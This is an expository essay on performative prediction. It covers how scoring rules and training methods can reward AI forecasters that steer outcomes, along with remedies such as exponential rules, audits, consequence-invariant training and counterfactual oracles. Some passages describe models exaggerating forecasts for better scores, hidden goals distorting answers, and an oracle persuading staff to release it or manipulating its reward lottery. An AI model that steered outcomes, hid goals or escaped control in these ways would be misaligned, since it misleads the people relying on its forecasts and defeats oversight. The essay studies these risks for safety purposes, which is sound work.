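The slope of the honest score is how much the forecaster gains as the event becomes more likely, so it measures the incentive to steer. The curvature is how quickly that slope changes, and it determines how much a misreport lowers the score. The forecast that scores best is close to the truth if the influence is weak, the incentive to steer is small or the penalty for misreporting is large.

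For the Brier score, the slope divided by the curvature is the distance between the announcement and 50%. In the charity example the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the forecaster's 7.5-point error. Since no announcement is more than 50 points from 50%, an influence of 0.25 can make the best-scoring forecast wrong by at most 12.5 points. This happens when the self-consistent forecast is about 83%. The forecaster then announces 100%, and the event's chance is 87.5%.

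The logarithmic score limits the error more tightly, to about 0.224 times the strength of the influence, or 5.6 percentage points for an influence of 0.25. The best announcement for the charity appeal is then about 77% instead of 80%. The logarithmic score also never rewards announcing 100% unless the announcement would make the event certain, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. But an error of a few tenths of a percentage point can still be serious near 0% or 100%. For example, a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1% understates a risk tenfold.

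A forecast with a small error can still be far from the self-consistent one. Oesterheld and colleagues limit that distance to the limit on the error divided by one minus the strength of the influence. For the charity appeal this gives 7.5 ÷ 0.75 = 10 points, which is again exact. As the strength approaches 1, the limit becomes useless. They give an example in which people follow the forecast almost completely:

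f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and 0.8 above that.

The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, and its expected penalty is 0.16. Announcing 0% instead lowers the event's chance to 2.4% and the expected penalty to 0.024. Most people would call an error of 2.4 percentage points excellent, but the forecast has made a likely event rare.

### Scoring rules that resist steering

The limit on the error depends on slope divided by curvature, so a designer can look for a rule that keeps this ratio small for every forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes the error can be made as small as desired if the designer knows an upper limit on how strong the influence is. Their rules use an honest score that grows exponentially with the event's probability, p. If its slope is e^(Kp), its curvature is K times that, so the ratio is always 1/K. With K = 25 and an influence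 of 0.25, the error can't exceed one percentage point. The best announcement for the charity appeal falls from 80% to 71.3%, and the appeal then has a 70.3% chance.

The drawback is that the cost of a given misreport also grows exponentially. The next table compares the cost of the same small misreport at true probabilities of 75% and 25%, again for an influence of 0.25:

| Largest error allowed | Cost at 75% relative to cost at 25% |
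|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 times |
| 2 points | about 520 times |
| 1 point | about 270,000 times |

Halving the allowed error squares the ratio. A person paid under the strictest of these rules could earn a very large sum by forecasting one question carefully and almost nothing by taking the same care with another. Training an AI system under that rule would give it little reward for learning about events with a 25% chance. The least strict rule is usable, but it barely improves on the logarithmic score, which already keeps the error below 5.6 points.

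Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with the same guarantee must have stakes that grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks, even if the designer considers only probabilities between 25% and 75%.

### Three or more outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, even the exponential solution is unavailable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given strength of influence, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is weak, halving it roughly halves this error.

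A third outcome gives the forecaster another way to misreport. Suppose that candidates A, B and C have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that this forecast is self-consistent. The Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result, so the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.540. If the forecaster instead announces 60%, 20% and 20%, A's opponents no longer know which challenger to unite behind. They split their votes, and the chances become 65%, 25% and 10%. The forecast's error adds 0.015 to the penalty, but the part due to uncertainty about the winner falls to 0.505, for a total of 0.520. The forecaster has misreported the contest between B and C to make A's victory more certain.

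The proof uses the same idea for every rule. With three outcomes, many sets of probabilities have the same honest score, and they form lines like the contours on a map. A small misreport along a contour lowers the expected score only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response in which moving the forecast along the contour moves the true probabilities towards a better score, and show that this gain exceeds the loss from misreporting. Splitting the election into three yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate, doesn't avoid the problem, because if the answers add up to 100%, the three scores together are another proper rule for three outcomes.

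### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters with linear influence to see how large the errors typically are under the Brier score. For two outcomes, they varied the strength of the influence from 0 to 1, and the worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a strength of 0.5. At 0.5, a forecaster whose self-consistent forecast is just over 50% scores best by announcing 100%, which makes the event about 75% likely. With stronger influence, the worst error shrinks because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely.

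They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes. For each function, they randomly drew the outcome probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced each outcome as certain. A forecast that spread probability across several outcomes produced the average of those results, weighted by the forecast probabilities. They dropped 52 cases because the computation took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

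The mean error of the score-maximising forecast was 0.100, and its mean distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. Both figures are Euclidean distances, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for each outcome. For example, overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would give an error of about 0.100. Half the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138, so a minority of large errors raised the average.

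The error correlated more strongly with the position of the self-consistent forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. So a designer who knows only how strong a forecaster's influence is will have a poor idea of the likely error.

These averages come from randomly generated worlds and aren't estimates for real forecasters. The reported figures imply an average strength of influence of about 0.56, more than twice that in the charity example. A real forecaster might have much less influence, and then the errors would usually be smaller. Real responses are also nonlinear and can change abruptly. Donors who hear that an appeal is certain to succeed may decide that it doesn't need their money, so the influence could reverse exactly where a linear model recommends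 the most extreme announcement. The simulated forecaster also knows the response function perfectly and never loses credibility, whereas real donors would eventually notice that appeals rated at 100% often fail. The simulations do show that errors of several points can occur without a carefully chosen counterexample.

### Fining the forecaster

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring rule. The forecaster knows p, the event's probability before the forecast has any effect, and should report it. An auditor is more likely to catch a misreport that is far from p, and a forecaster who is caught pays a fine.

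In Chan's main model the event drifts towards the forecast, as in the charity example. Let a be the strength of the influence and c the fine, and suppose that the chance of being caught is the squared gap between the report and p. Under the Brier score, the best report is

p + a(2p − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4a),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. With a = 0.25 and p = 0.7, the forecaster exaggerates by 0.1/(2c + 1). If there is no fine, that is the familiar ten points. A fine of 0.5 reduces it to five points and a fine of 4.5 reduces it to one. For comparison, the worst possible Brier penalty is 1.

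Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, no fine removes the exaggeration completely unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. The fine has the same weakness as the error term in the Brier score, since for a small enough misreport the expected fine is smaller than the gain from influence. Chan's solution is to replace the accuracy score with a flat payment and keep the same audits. Steering then earns the forecaster nothing, so any positive fine makes the honest report the best one.

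But the auditor has to know p, or at least have evidence about it, and a client who knew p would not need a forecaster. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability. Investigators can subpoena a financial institution's documents and compare the published figure with what the staff believed. Chan finds it unclear how to impose such penalties on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from a model's reward during training, but would still need a way to find out what probability the model had actually estimated.

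Reporting p can also be inaccurate. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts pull the event's probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If p is 70%, announcing 70% lowers the probability to 66.8%, while announcing 67.5% would match the probability it produces. Audits that enforce a report of 70% would therefore make the forecaster publish an inaccurate figure. Without audits, the forecaster would do best under the Brier score by announcing about 65%, so steering leads to understatement in this model and to exaggeration in the drift model.

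### When forecasts can affect decisions in any way

The exponential rules work because the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. Without such a limit, some events have no correct forecast, so Boeken and colleagues ask what scoring rules can achieve in a case where one always exists. The forecaster states the event's probability under each action a decision-maker might take, and the forecast affects the event only by changing the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that even in this case, no ordinary scoring rule makes correct forecasts optimal for every way of choosing the action, except trivial rules such as one that always gives the same score.

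In one of their examples, a decision-maker chooses between two actions. The event has a 50% chance under the first and a 25% chance under the second. The decision-maker takes the second action only if the forecast for the first is at most 40% and the forecast for the second is at least 40%. A forecaster who reports the true figures leads the decision-maker to take the first action, and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 40% for both leads the decision-maker to take the second action, whose outcome is easier to predict, and has an expected penalty of 0.21. The second forecaster scores better even though the forecast for the action taken is off by 15 percentage points. Choosing the action at random a third of the time narrows the gap, but misreporting still earns the lower expected penalty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24 for the true figures.

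The general proof follows the same pattern, with one event that is hard to predict and one that is easy. A slightly wrong forecast of the easy event can still score better than a correct forecast of the hard one. If the decision-maker brings about the easy event only after hearing that wrong forecast, the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for giving it.

Few real decision-makers behave so perversely, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary ones cause large errors. But it does mean that nobody can certify a scoring rule as safe without knowing something about how people will use the forecasts. The theorem is compatible with the exponential rules of Oesterheld and colleagues, because those rules rely on a response that changes gradually and this decision-maker switches abruptly at 40%. Clients who know how they will decide can do better, though scoring conditional forecasts has its own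 difficulties.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the uncertainty term from the two-term formula, because that term creates the reward for steering. This leaves only the penalty (p − f(p))², which they call the performative divergence. In the charity example, announcing 70% brings no penalty and announcing 80% brings a penalty of 0.0056, so the self-consistent forecast scores best. With an influence of 0.5, the false certainty of 100% brings a penalty of 0.0225.

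The difficulty is that the scorer never sees f(p), only whether each appeal succeeds or fails. Boeken and colleagues solve this by using at least two independent outcomes produced under the same forecast. If n is the number of outcomes and m is the share in which the event happened, the penalty is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

With two outcomes, this is the same as multiplying the two errors together. Suppose the forecaster announces 80% for two similar appeals. If both succeed, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both fail, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one succeeds and one fails, the errors have opposite signs and the penalty is −0.16, which is a reward. When each appeal really has a 72.5% chance, the average penalty is about 0.0056, which is the square of the difference between 80% and 72.5%. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

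The subtraction matters because chance variation would otherwise bring back the reward for steering. Without it, the average penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))/n.

With one outcome, this is the ordinary Brier score. With ten outcomes per forecast, the uncertainty term is a tenth as large, and the best-scoring announcement for the charity appeals falls from 80% to 70.9%. So even a scorer who ignores the correction can remove most of the incentive to steer by judging each forecast against several outcomes.

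Boeken and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate doesn't affect the incentive, since the forecaster minimises the average penalty. However, variance makes steering harder to detect. In the example, individual penalties vary by about 0.2 around an average of 0.0056. A scorer would need about 5,300 pairs of appeals for that average to be two standard errors above zero.

The method also needs repeated outcomes, so it doesn't suit one-off events such as a particular bank's failure or next month's election. If a scorer pools different events that received the same forecast, the penalty measures only calibration. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, would then get a perfect score on average, because the method removes the uncertainty term, which rewards telling wet days from dry ones as well as steering. Pooling is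 safe only if the forecaster had no way to tell the cases apart.

Finally, the guarantee requires that a correct forecast exists, and none does for the troubled bank that the regulator rescues once the forecast reaches 50%. If several forecasts would each come true, they all have an average penalty of zero, so the score doesn't favor any of them.

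## Which training methods reward steering

Whether an AI system learns to steer depends on both which score its developers choose and how they use it. For the charity appeal, announcing 80% gets a better average Brier score than announcing the self-consistent 70%. A system that compares possible announcements by the score each would get, taking the donors' reactions into account, will therefore choose 80%. A system that repeatedly fits its forecast to observed results would not keep announcing 80%, because it would find that only 72.5% of appeals succeeded and lower its forecast.

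### Fitting a forecast to observed results

When a developer retrains a model to match the results of its own forecasts, the forecasts move just as they do under repeated correction. For the charity appeal, each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap between the forecast and 70%. A model that starts at 30% moves to 60%, 67.5% and then 69.4%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 72.5% and then 70.6%, so retraining undoes the steering even though the average score gets worse.

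A little calculus shows why. As the announcement p rises, the average Brier penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + s(1 − 2p),

where s is the strength of the influence, here 0.25. The part before the plus sign is the change in the penalty if the results stay as they are. The rest comes from the forecast changing the results. Retraining responds only to the first part, because the developer's records show what happened after the old forecast and not what would have happened after a different one. At 70% the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so a slightly higher announcement would lower the penalty, but nothing in the records reveals this. At 80% the two parts cancel.

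### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, generalised this contrast. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat it as the start of the field in machine learning. In its framework, deploying a model changes the data the developer later collects. A stable model does at least as well as any other on the data that results from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest average penalty when the developer judges each model on the data that model would produce. For the charity appeal, the stable model announces the self-consistent 70% and the optimal one announces the score-maximising 80%.

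A stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check stability by retraining a model on the data it has produced and seeing whether it changes. To check that a model is optimal, the developer must know how people would respond to every alternative. Finding an optimal model therefore usually requires exploration (trying out different models to see what happens), whereas retraining often reaches a stable model quickly.

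Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the charity appeal |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | The most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model | 0.25 |
| β (smoothness) | The most that the slope of the penalty can change for each unit of change in the data or the model | 2 |
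| γ (strong convexity) | The least that the slope of the penalty rises for each unit of change in the model | 2 |

For a single result y, which is 1 or 0, the slope of the Brier penalty is 2(p − y). It changes by 2 for each unit of change in p or y, so β and γ are both 2. The condition therefore requires ε, the strength of the influence, to be below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.25 here and matches the sequence above. If drivers react so strongly that the forecasts alternate between 80% and 20%, ε is 1 and the condition fails.

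Neural networks generally don't meet the requirement on γ, because the penalty can have many low points as their internal settings vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead treats the data as depending on a network's predictions, not directly on its settings. It again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model.

### What common training set-ups reward

Training can reward steering only if a model's forecasts affect the results used to train or select it. Even then, it depends on how the developer uses those results:

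| Set-up | Can forecasts affect the results used? | Does it reward steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on questions that have already been resolved | No | No |
| Refitting to the results of published forecasts | Yes | No, because fitting treats the results as given |
| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the model version with the best live accuracy | Yes | Yes, if each version affects its own results |
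| Competing for clients on past accuracy | Yes | Yes, if each firm affects its own results |

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the question is about last year's election, no answer can change who won, so steering can't increase the reward. But suppose a system announces 70% for some live fundraising appeals and 80% for others. If its average penalty is 0.210 for the first group and 0.205 for the second, training favours 80%. This happens even if the developer intended to reward accuracy and the system started with no information that donors read its forecasts.

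However, a difference of 0.005 is hard to detect. The system would need to make each announcement for about 17,000 appeals before the difference reached two standard errors. With an influence of 0.5, announcing 100% lowers the penalty from 0.210 to 0.150, and about 180 appeals for each announcement would be enough. So training may never teach a forecaster with little influence to steer, but it could quickly teach one with a lot. A system that answers many kinds of question might also learn a general habit of exaggerating from their combined evidence, even if no single kind provides enough.

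Selecting versions by live accuracy can have the same effect without reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains two versions on old data, and by chance one announces 70% for these appeals and the other 80%. Each version handles its own set of live appeals, and the developer keeps the one with the better score, which over enough appeals is the 80% version. Competition between companies works the same way if each serves its own clients and charities hire whichever has the best record.

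The developer can avoid this by scoring both versions on the same appeals. If donors see only the forecast of 80%, the chance of success is 72.5% for both versions. The published 80% forecast then has an average penalty of 0.205, compared with 0.200 for the unpublished 70% forecast, so the version that steered scores worse. Hudson's proposal to make forecasters compete against each other relies on a similar comparison.

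### Steering that nobody trained for

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if developers never deliberately train a model on the effects of its own forecasts. One is selection, either among versions of a model or among competing companies. Another is search, where a developer builds a system that considers several forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, or a model learns to do this during training. For example, a language model could draft forecasts of 70% and 80%, reason about how donors would react to each, and announce the one it expected to score better. It could do this without thousands of trial appeals if it understood donors well.

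The third route is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations that its training didn't cover. A model trained only on past events may later find itself in a position to influence the events it forecasts. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that the historical data don't determine what it will do then. Take the road where the chance of a jam is 80% if nobody announces a forecast, and 0.8 − 0.3p if the radio announces p. A developer trains three models on evenings without a broadcast, and all three learn to answer 80%. Once the radio starts broadcasting their answers, they could behave quite differently:

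| What the model learned to do | Announcement | Resulting chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an evening without a broadcast | 80% | 56% |
| Find the self-consistent forecast | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Find the forecast with the best score | 59.4% | 62.2% |

All three models scored identically in training, so the developer couldn't have told them apart by accuracy. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores the effects of its forecasts when choosing them, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default and don't know how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful that oracles will be "myopic", meaning they would judge each forecast only by its own result and not by its effect on later forecasts. But a myopic oracle might still steer the event it is forecasting.

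Finally, Hudson suggests that steering could arise if developers one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its penalty. The argument that fitting ignores a forecast's effects might not apply to such a process.

Hudson also tested what happens when gradient descent does take those effects into account. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions with the most attractive predictions. Training adjusted the predictions for their effect on the choice as well as for their accuracy. The model became very accurate about the actions that the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the model badly misjudged an action,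 training pushed it to discourage that action, so it had less opportunity to correct the mistake. Training the model on historical data first made no major difference. In a separate test, a model that already steered did so less after Hudson stopped training it on its effect on the choice.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a change in the training method alone could make a system start steering, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They worried that developers might rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what kept it hidden. For the test, they designed two tasks so simple that a system exposed to the incentive would almost certainly act on it.

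In one task, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and is penalized by the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. It can therefore make the next round easier by accepting an extra penalty of about 0.25 now. The researchers wanted it to ignore this opportunity.

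The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Always defecting therefore averages minus half a point per round, compared with zero for always cooperating. The researchers set the system to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected. If it cooperated, the effects of its moves on later rounds must have shaped its behaviour.

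With ordinary training methods, systems almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. With large populations, the systems often failed both tasks, although the researchers had not changed how they scored them. A copy that happened to make its own future easier did well in the next comparison and was therefore copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

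This explanation doesn't cover every failure, because some occurred when the method compared the copies after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit when it is compared with the others. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action and doesn't use a population. Moves mostly followed moves of the same kind, so cooperating seemed to bring a higher reward than defecting. In three of five runs, the system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. So a developer can't rule out steering just by setting a system to maximize only its immediate reward.

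The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping. They moved the copies between environments after every round, so that a different copy benefited when one made the future easier. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although in one setting with a population of ten, systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping would not help with the charity appeal, because the forecast changes the same event that determines its score.

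Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. A recommender predicted which type of article each user would click and placed an article of that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could become more accurate either by modelling its users better or by changing which users returned and what they liked. The team ran 20 trials, with and without population-based training.

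Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Below 60%, they changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the opportunity to influence users. Context swapping didn't work here.

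These experiments are good evidence that selection can reward steering when the basic training method does not. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed each environment to make steering possible and used very small models. In the news simulation, users would have changed somewhat anyway, and the experiment measured only how much the training method added to that change. Unlike the models in these experiments, a language model trained to forecast may already know a great deal about how people respond to forecasts before anyone rewards it.

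### Training without feedback from deployment

One response is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's deployed outputs never reward or select that system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Scientist AI, a design for an oracle that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The developer begins with a fixed set of records. The correct answer to any question is the probability that follows from those records by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Training penalises any departure from this answer. The developer may not reward, rank or select a model because of what its forecasts have caused or might cause. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by checking which made better forecasts after release. The developer can add results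 observed after release to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. This resembles the refitting that led the charity forecast to 70%, provided nobody uses the results to decide which models to keep.

The design also treats the model's own published forecast as an intervention, meaning something set from outside. Suppose a ministry learns that an oracle gives a bank an 80% chance of failing. It might conclude that the oracle has seen something bad in the accounts. But if someone had just typed 80% into the announcement, the ministry would learn nothing about the accounts from it, though the announcement could still frighten depositors. Scientist AI must answer questions about this second case, such as "how likely is the bank to fail if someone sets the announced figure to 80%?" It may consider how the announcement would affect the future, but may not treat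 it as evidence about the past. For the charity appeal, it would give 70% for an announcement of 70% and 72.5% for an announcement of 80%. Separate software, which people can inspect, then decides what to publish.

In an earlier version of the proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. The 2026 design instead requires the model to learn how its forecasts affect outcomes, and tries to ensure that training gives it no incentive to use that influence. To help it learn, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

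They also define consequence invariance mathematically. If the model's starting assumptions can't distinguish two possible futures, swapping those futures should not change how training treats the model. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the forecast probability of moving up is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A model could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it was below 5 and a likely fall whenever it was above. The definition excludes such a model, because the mirror image of its behaviour would steer the number towards −5.

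However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror test doesn't exclude a model that steers the number towards zero, since that behaviour is its own mirror image. It also wouldn't exclude a model that always pushes the number further from zero, which makes each step easier to predict. In this example, protection against steering for a better score therefore has to come from the ban on feedback.

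### What the safety bound assumes

Even without feedback, training might produce a dangerous model by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group untrained models by how far their answers are from the correct ones, and find the share of dangerous models in each group. R is the largest of these shares. C is the most by which training can multiply the share in any group. If at most one model in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that by 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. (These figures are only an illustration.)

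A model counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The filter withholds any forecast that the model itself estimates to be too harmful, so the model can cause harm only by underestimating the danger of its own answers, probably many times and in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few models would do this by chance. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users by giving each one 100 replies whose danger it underestimates. If 1% of models made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000 models would make all 10,000.

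The theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. This matters because a model that had learned one bad rule, such as "underestimate the risk of any answer that keeps users talking", might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The proof is short once C and R are given, but it is harder to show that both are small. Bengio and colleagues say that developers can't directly calculate either one. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous models, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

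The bound also provides little assurance about everyday steering. A model can announce 80% for a charity appeal through one modest error, without coordinated deception, so the argument that dangerous models are rare doesn't apply. Protection depends on training the model accurately enough, without feedback, and on the software that chooses what to publish. Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements rather than a finished system. They also say developers should not start from an existing language model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models people use now.

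### Whether a model could steer without being rewarded

A capable model might infer, without seeing an example in training, that some forecasts make themselves true. LessWrong members call such cases "Predict-O-Matic problems", after Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which is listed in the forum's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. Removing the reward for steering may not remove the knowledge needed to do it. A model that can predict donors' behaviour well enough to forecast the result of an appeal can also infer that announcing 80% would earn a better score than announcing 70%.

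Bengio and colleagues reply that having this knowledge doesn't create an incentive to use it. Their model should be able to predict how donors would respond to every announcement, because an accurate description of the world includes those responses. Each question about a particular announcement has one correct answer, and training penalises any other. Influencing future data wouldn't improve the model's training score either, because the current training run uses only the fixed dataset. The model also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

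This is a strong reply to the claim that accuracy training must produce steering, but a weaker one to the possibility that a model develops a goal of its own during training and pursues it after release. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a model would either reveal the goal in its written explanations for its forecasts or make a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. But they accept that a model could hold beliefs it can't express in language, and that a hidden goal could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter most for safety.

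## Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

Keeping the effects of published forecasts out of training removes the reward for steering, but it also prevents developers from simply rewarding a system for being right about live events. An older design, the counterfactual oracle, keeps this reward but gives it to a question-answering AI only when nobody reads its answer.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses a more dramatic danger than an exaggerated forecast. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from its computer, and that it would get the highest possible reward once free. If the oracle were switched off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to give such an answer. But an oracle that could never get a reward would have no reason to give a useful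 answer either, so the paper proposes a lottery to decide whether anyone reads the answer.

### How the lottery works

Suppose a radio station asks the oracle every afternoon how likely a jam is on the main road that evening. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether the forecast is broadcast. On about nine evenings out of ten, the station shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then broadcasts the forecast. On the other evenings, nobody sees the forecast, and software stores it, scores it once the traffic data arrive and rewards the oracle based on the score.

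The oracle must not be able to predict which evenings the draw will hide. Otherwise, it could forecast carefully on those evenings and announce anything on the rest. Paul Christiano's version, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also selects the training cases at random after the system has answered. The system then cannot distinguish hidden cases from published ones, so if it answers well on the hidden ones, it should answer just as well on the others.

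Training on old records does not ensure this. Three models trained on evenings without a broadcast could still give different answers once broadcasts began. Under the lottery, a model that gave the answer that would score best if broadcast would score poorly whenever the draw hid that answer. As Rubi and Johannes explain, this penalty trains the model to forecast as though its answer will stay hidden, even when that is unlikely.

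### Why the best answer leaves out the readers

Let h be the chance that the draw hides the answer, and let o be the answer. Published answers earn zero, so under the Brier score the average penalty over all evenings is

h × (average of (o − result)² on hidden evenings),

where the result is 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise. Nobody hears o on a hidden evening, so drivers behave the same way whatever it is. If m is the chance of a jam on those evenings, the average penalty is

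h × [(o − m)² + m(1 − m)].

This is the familiar formula, except that m doesn't depend on the forecast. The oracle can therefore reduce only the first term, and its best answer is o = m. This doesn't depend on h, because h multiplies the whole expression. The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, and for quantities such as profits, where the best answer is the expected value given that nobody reads the forecast.

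For the road where the chance of a jam is 80% without a forecast and 0.8 − 0.3p after a forecast of p, the two ways of scoring favour different answers:

| Announced chance of a jam | Average penalty if the station broadcasts and scores every forecast | Average penalty if it scores only a hidden tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4% | 0.236 | 0.0202 |
| 61.5% | 0.237 | 0.0194 |
| 80% | 0.304 | 0.0160 |

The lottery also means that the oracle gains nothing by escaping. A message that persuaded the station's staff to release it could work only on evenings when the oracle had already finished with a reward of zero. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring software or the draw. With the penalties above, an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by making sure the draw never hid an answer, because zero is better than any penalty.

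One draw can cover several questions, with the scores added together. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. One suitable rule gives a score of 2o − o² if the named outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't, where o is the probability the oracle reports. If the oracle reports honestly, its expected score is 0.36 for naming an outcome with a 60% chance and 0.09 for naming one with a 30% chance. It therefore maximises its expected score by naming the most likely outcome and reporting that outcome's true probability.

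### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network, which they trained to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit became

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast.

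The company with an undisturbed profit of 6 makes a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6 and the public sees the forecast. Its self-consistent forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error on those fell to zero because each company's hidden profit was a fixed number it could learn. Its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, because it was still forecasting the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast. Publishing a correct hidden-case forecast raises the profit by 30%, so the forecast for this company is 1.8 too low. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally, the mean squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19, and further training can't reduce it.

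Someone who knows how the public reacts can correct the forecast privately by multiplying 6 by 1.3 to get 7.8. But publishing 7.8 would raise the profit again, to 8.88.

The experiment illustrates the derivation well but is weak evidence that the design would restrain a capable system. The network fitted its forecasts to recorded profits, and that kind of training doesn't reward steering even when the forecasts are public. If Armstrong and O'Rourke had trained it on the published cases instead, repeated fitting would have moved its forecasts towards 10.5. A harder test would check whether the lottery stops a system that has already learned to steer.

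### Keeping the hidden answers hidden

The scoring software must determine the outcome without human help, so the question must be precise and the source of the result must be settled in advance. The station might define a jam on the road as an average speed below 20 kilometres an hour, measured by roadside sensors. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the harder example of predicting whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment when the draw hides the answer. The design is therefore easiest to use for events that will happen anyway.

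For the lottery to work, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after the draw hides the first oracle's answer. Suppose the station always asked a second oracle on those evenings and broadcast its forecast of 80%. The chance of a jam on those evenings would then be 56%, so the first oracle would learn to answer 56%. It would be forecasting what happens when drivers have heard a forecast, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

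Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule, since they presumably want an answer to every question and could ask again in different words. Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. If the station hides its forecast for the main road but broadcasts one for the bypass, drivers may guess the hidden forecast. A single draw should therefore cover all closely related questions.

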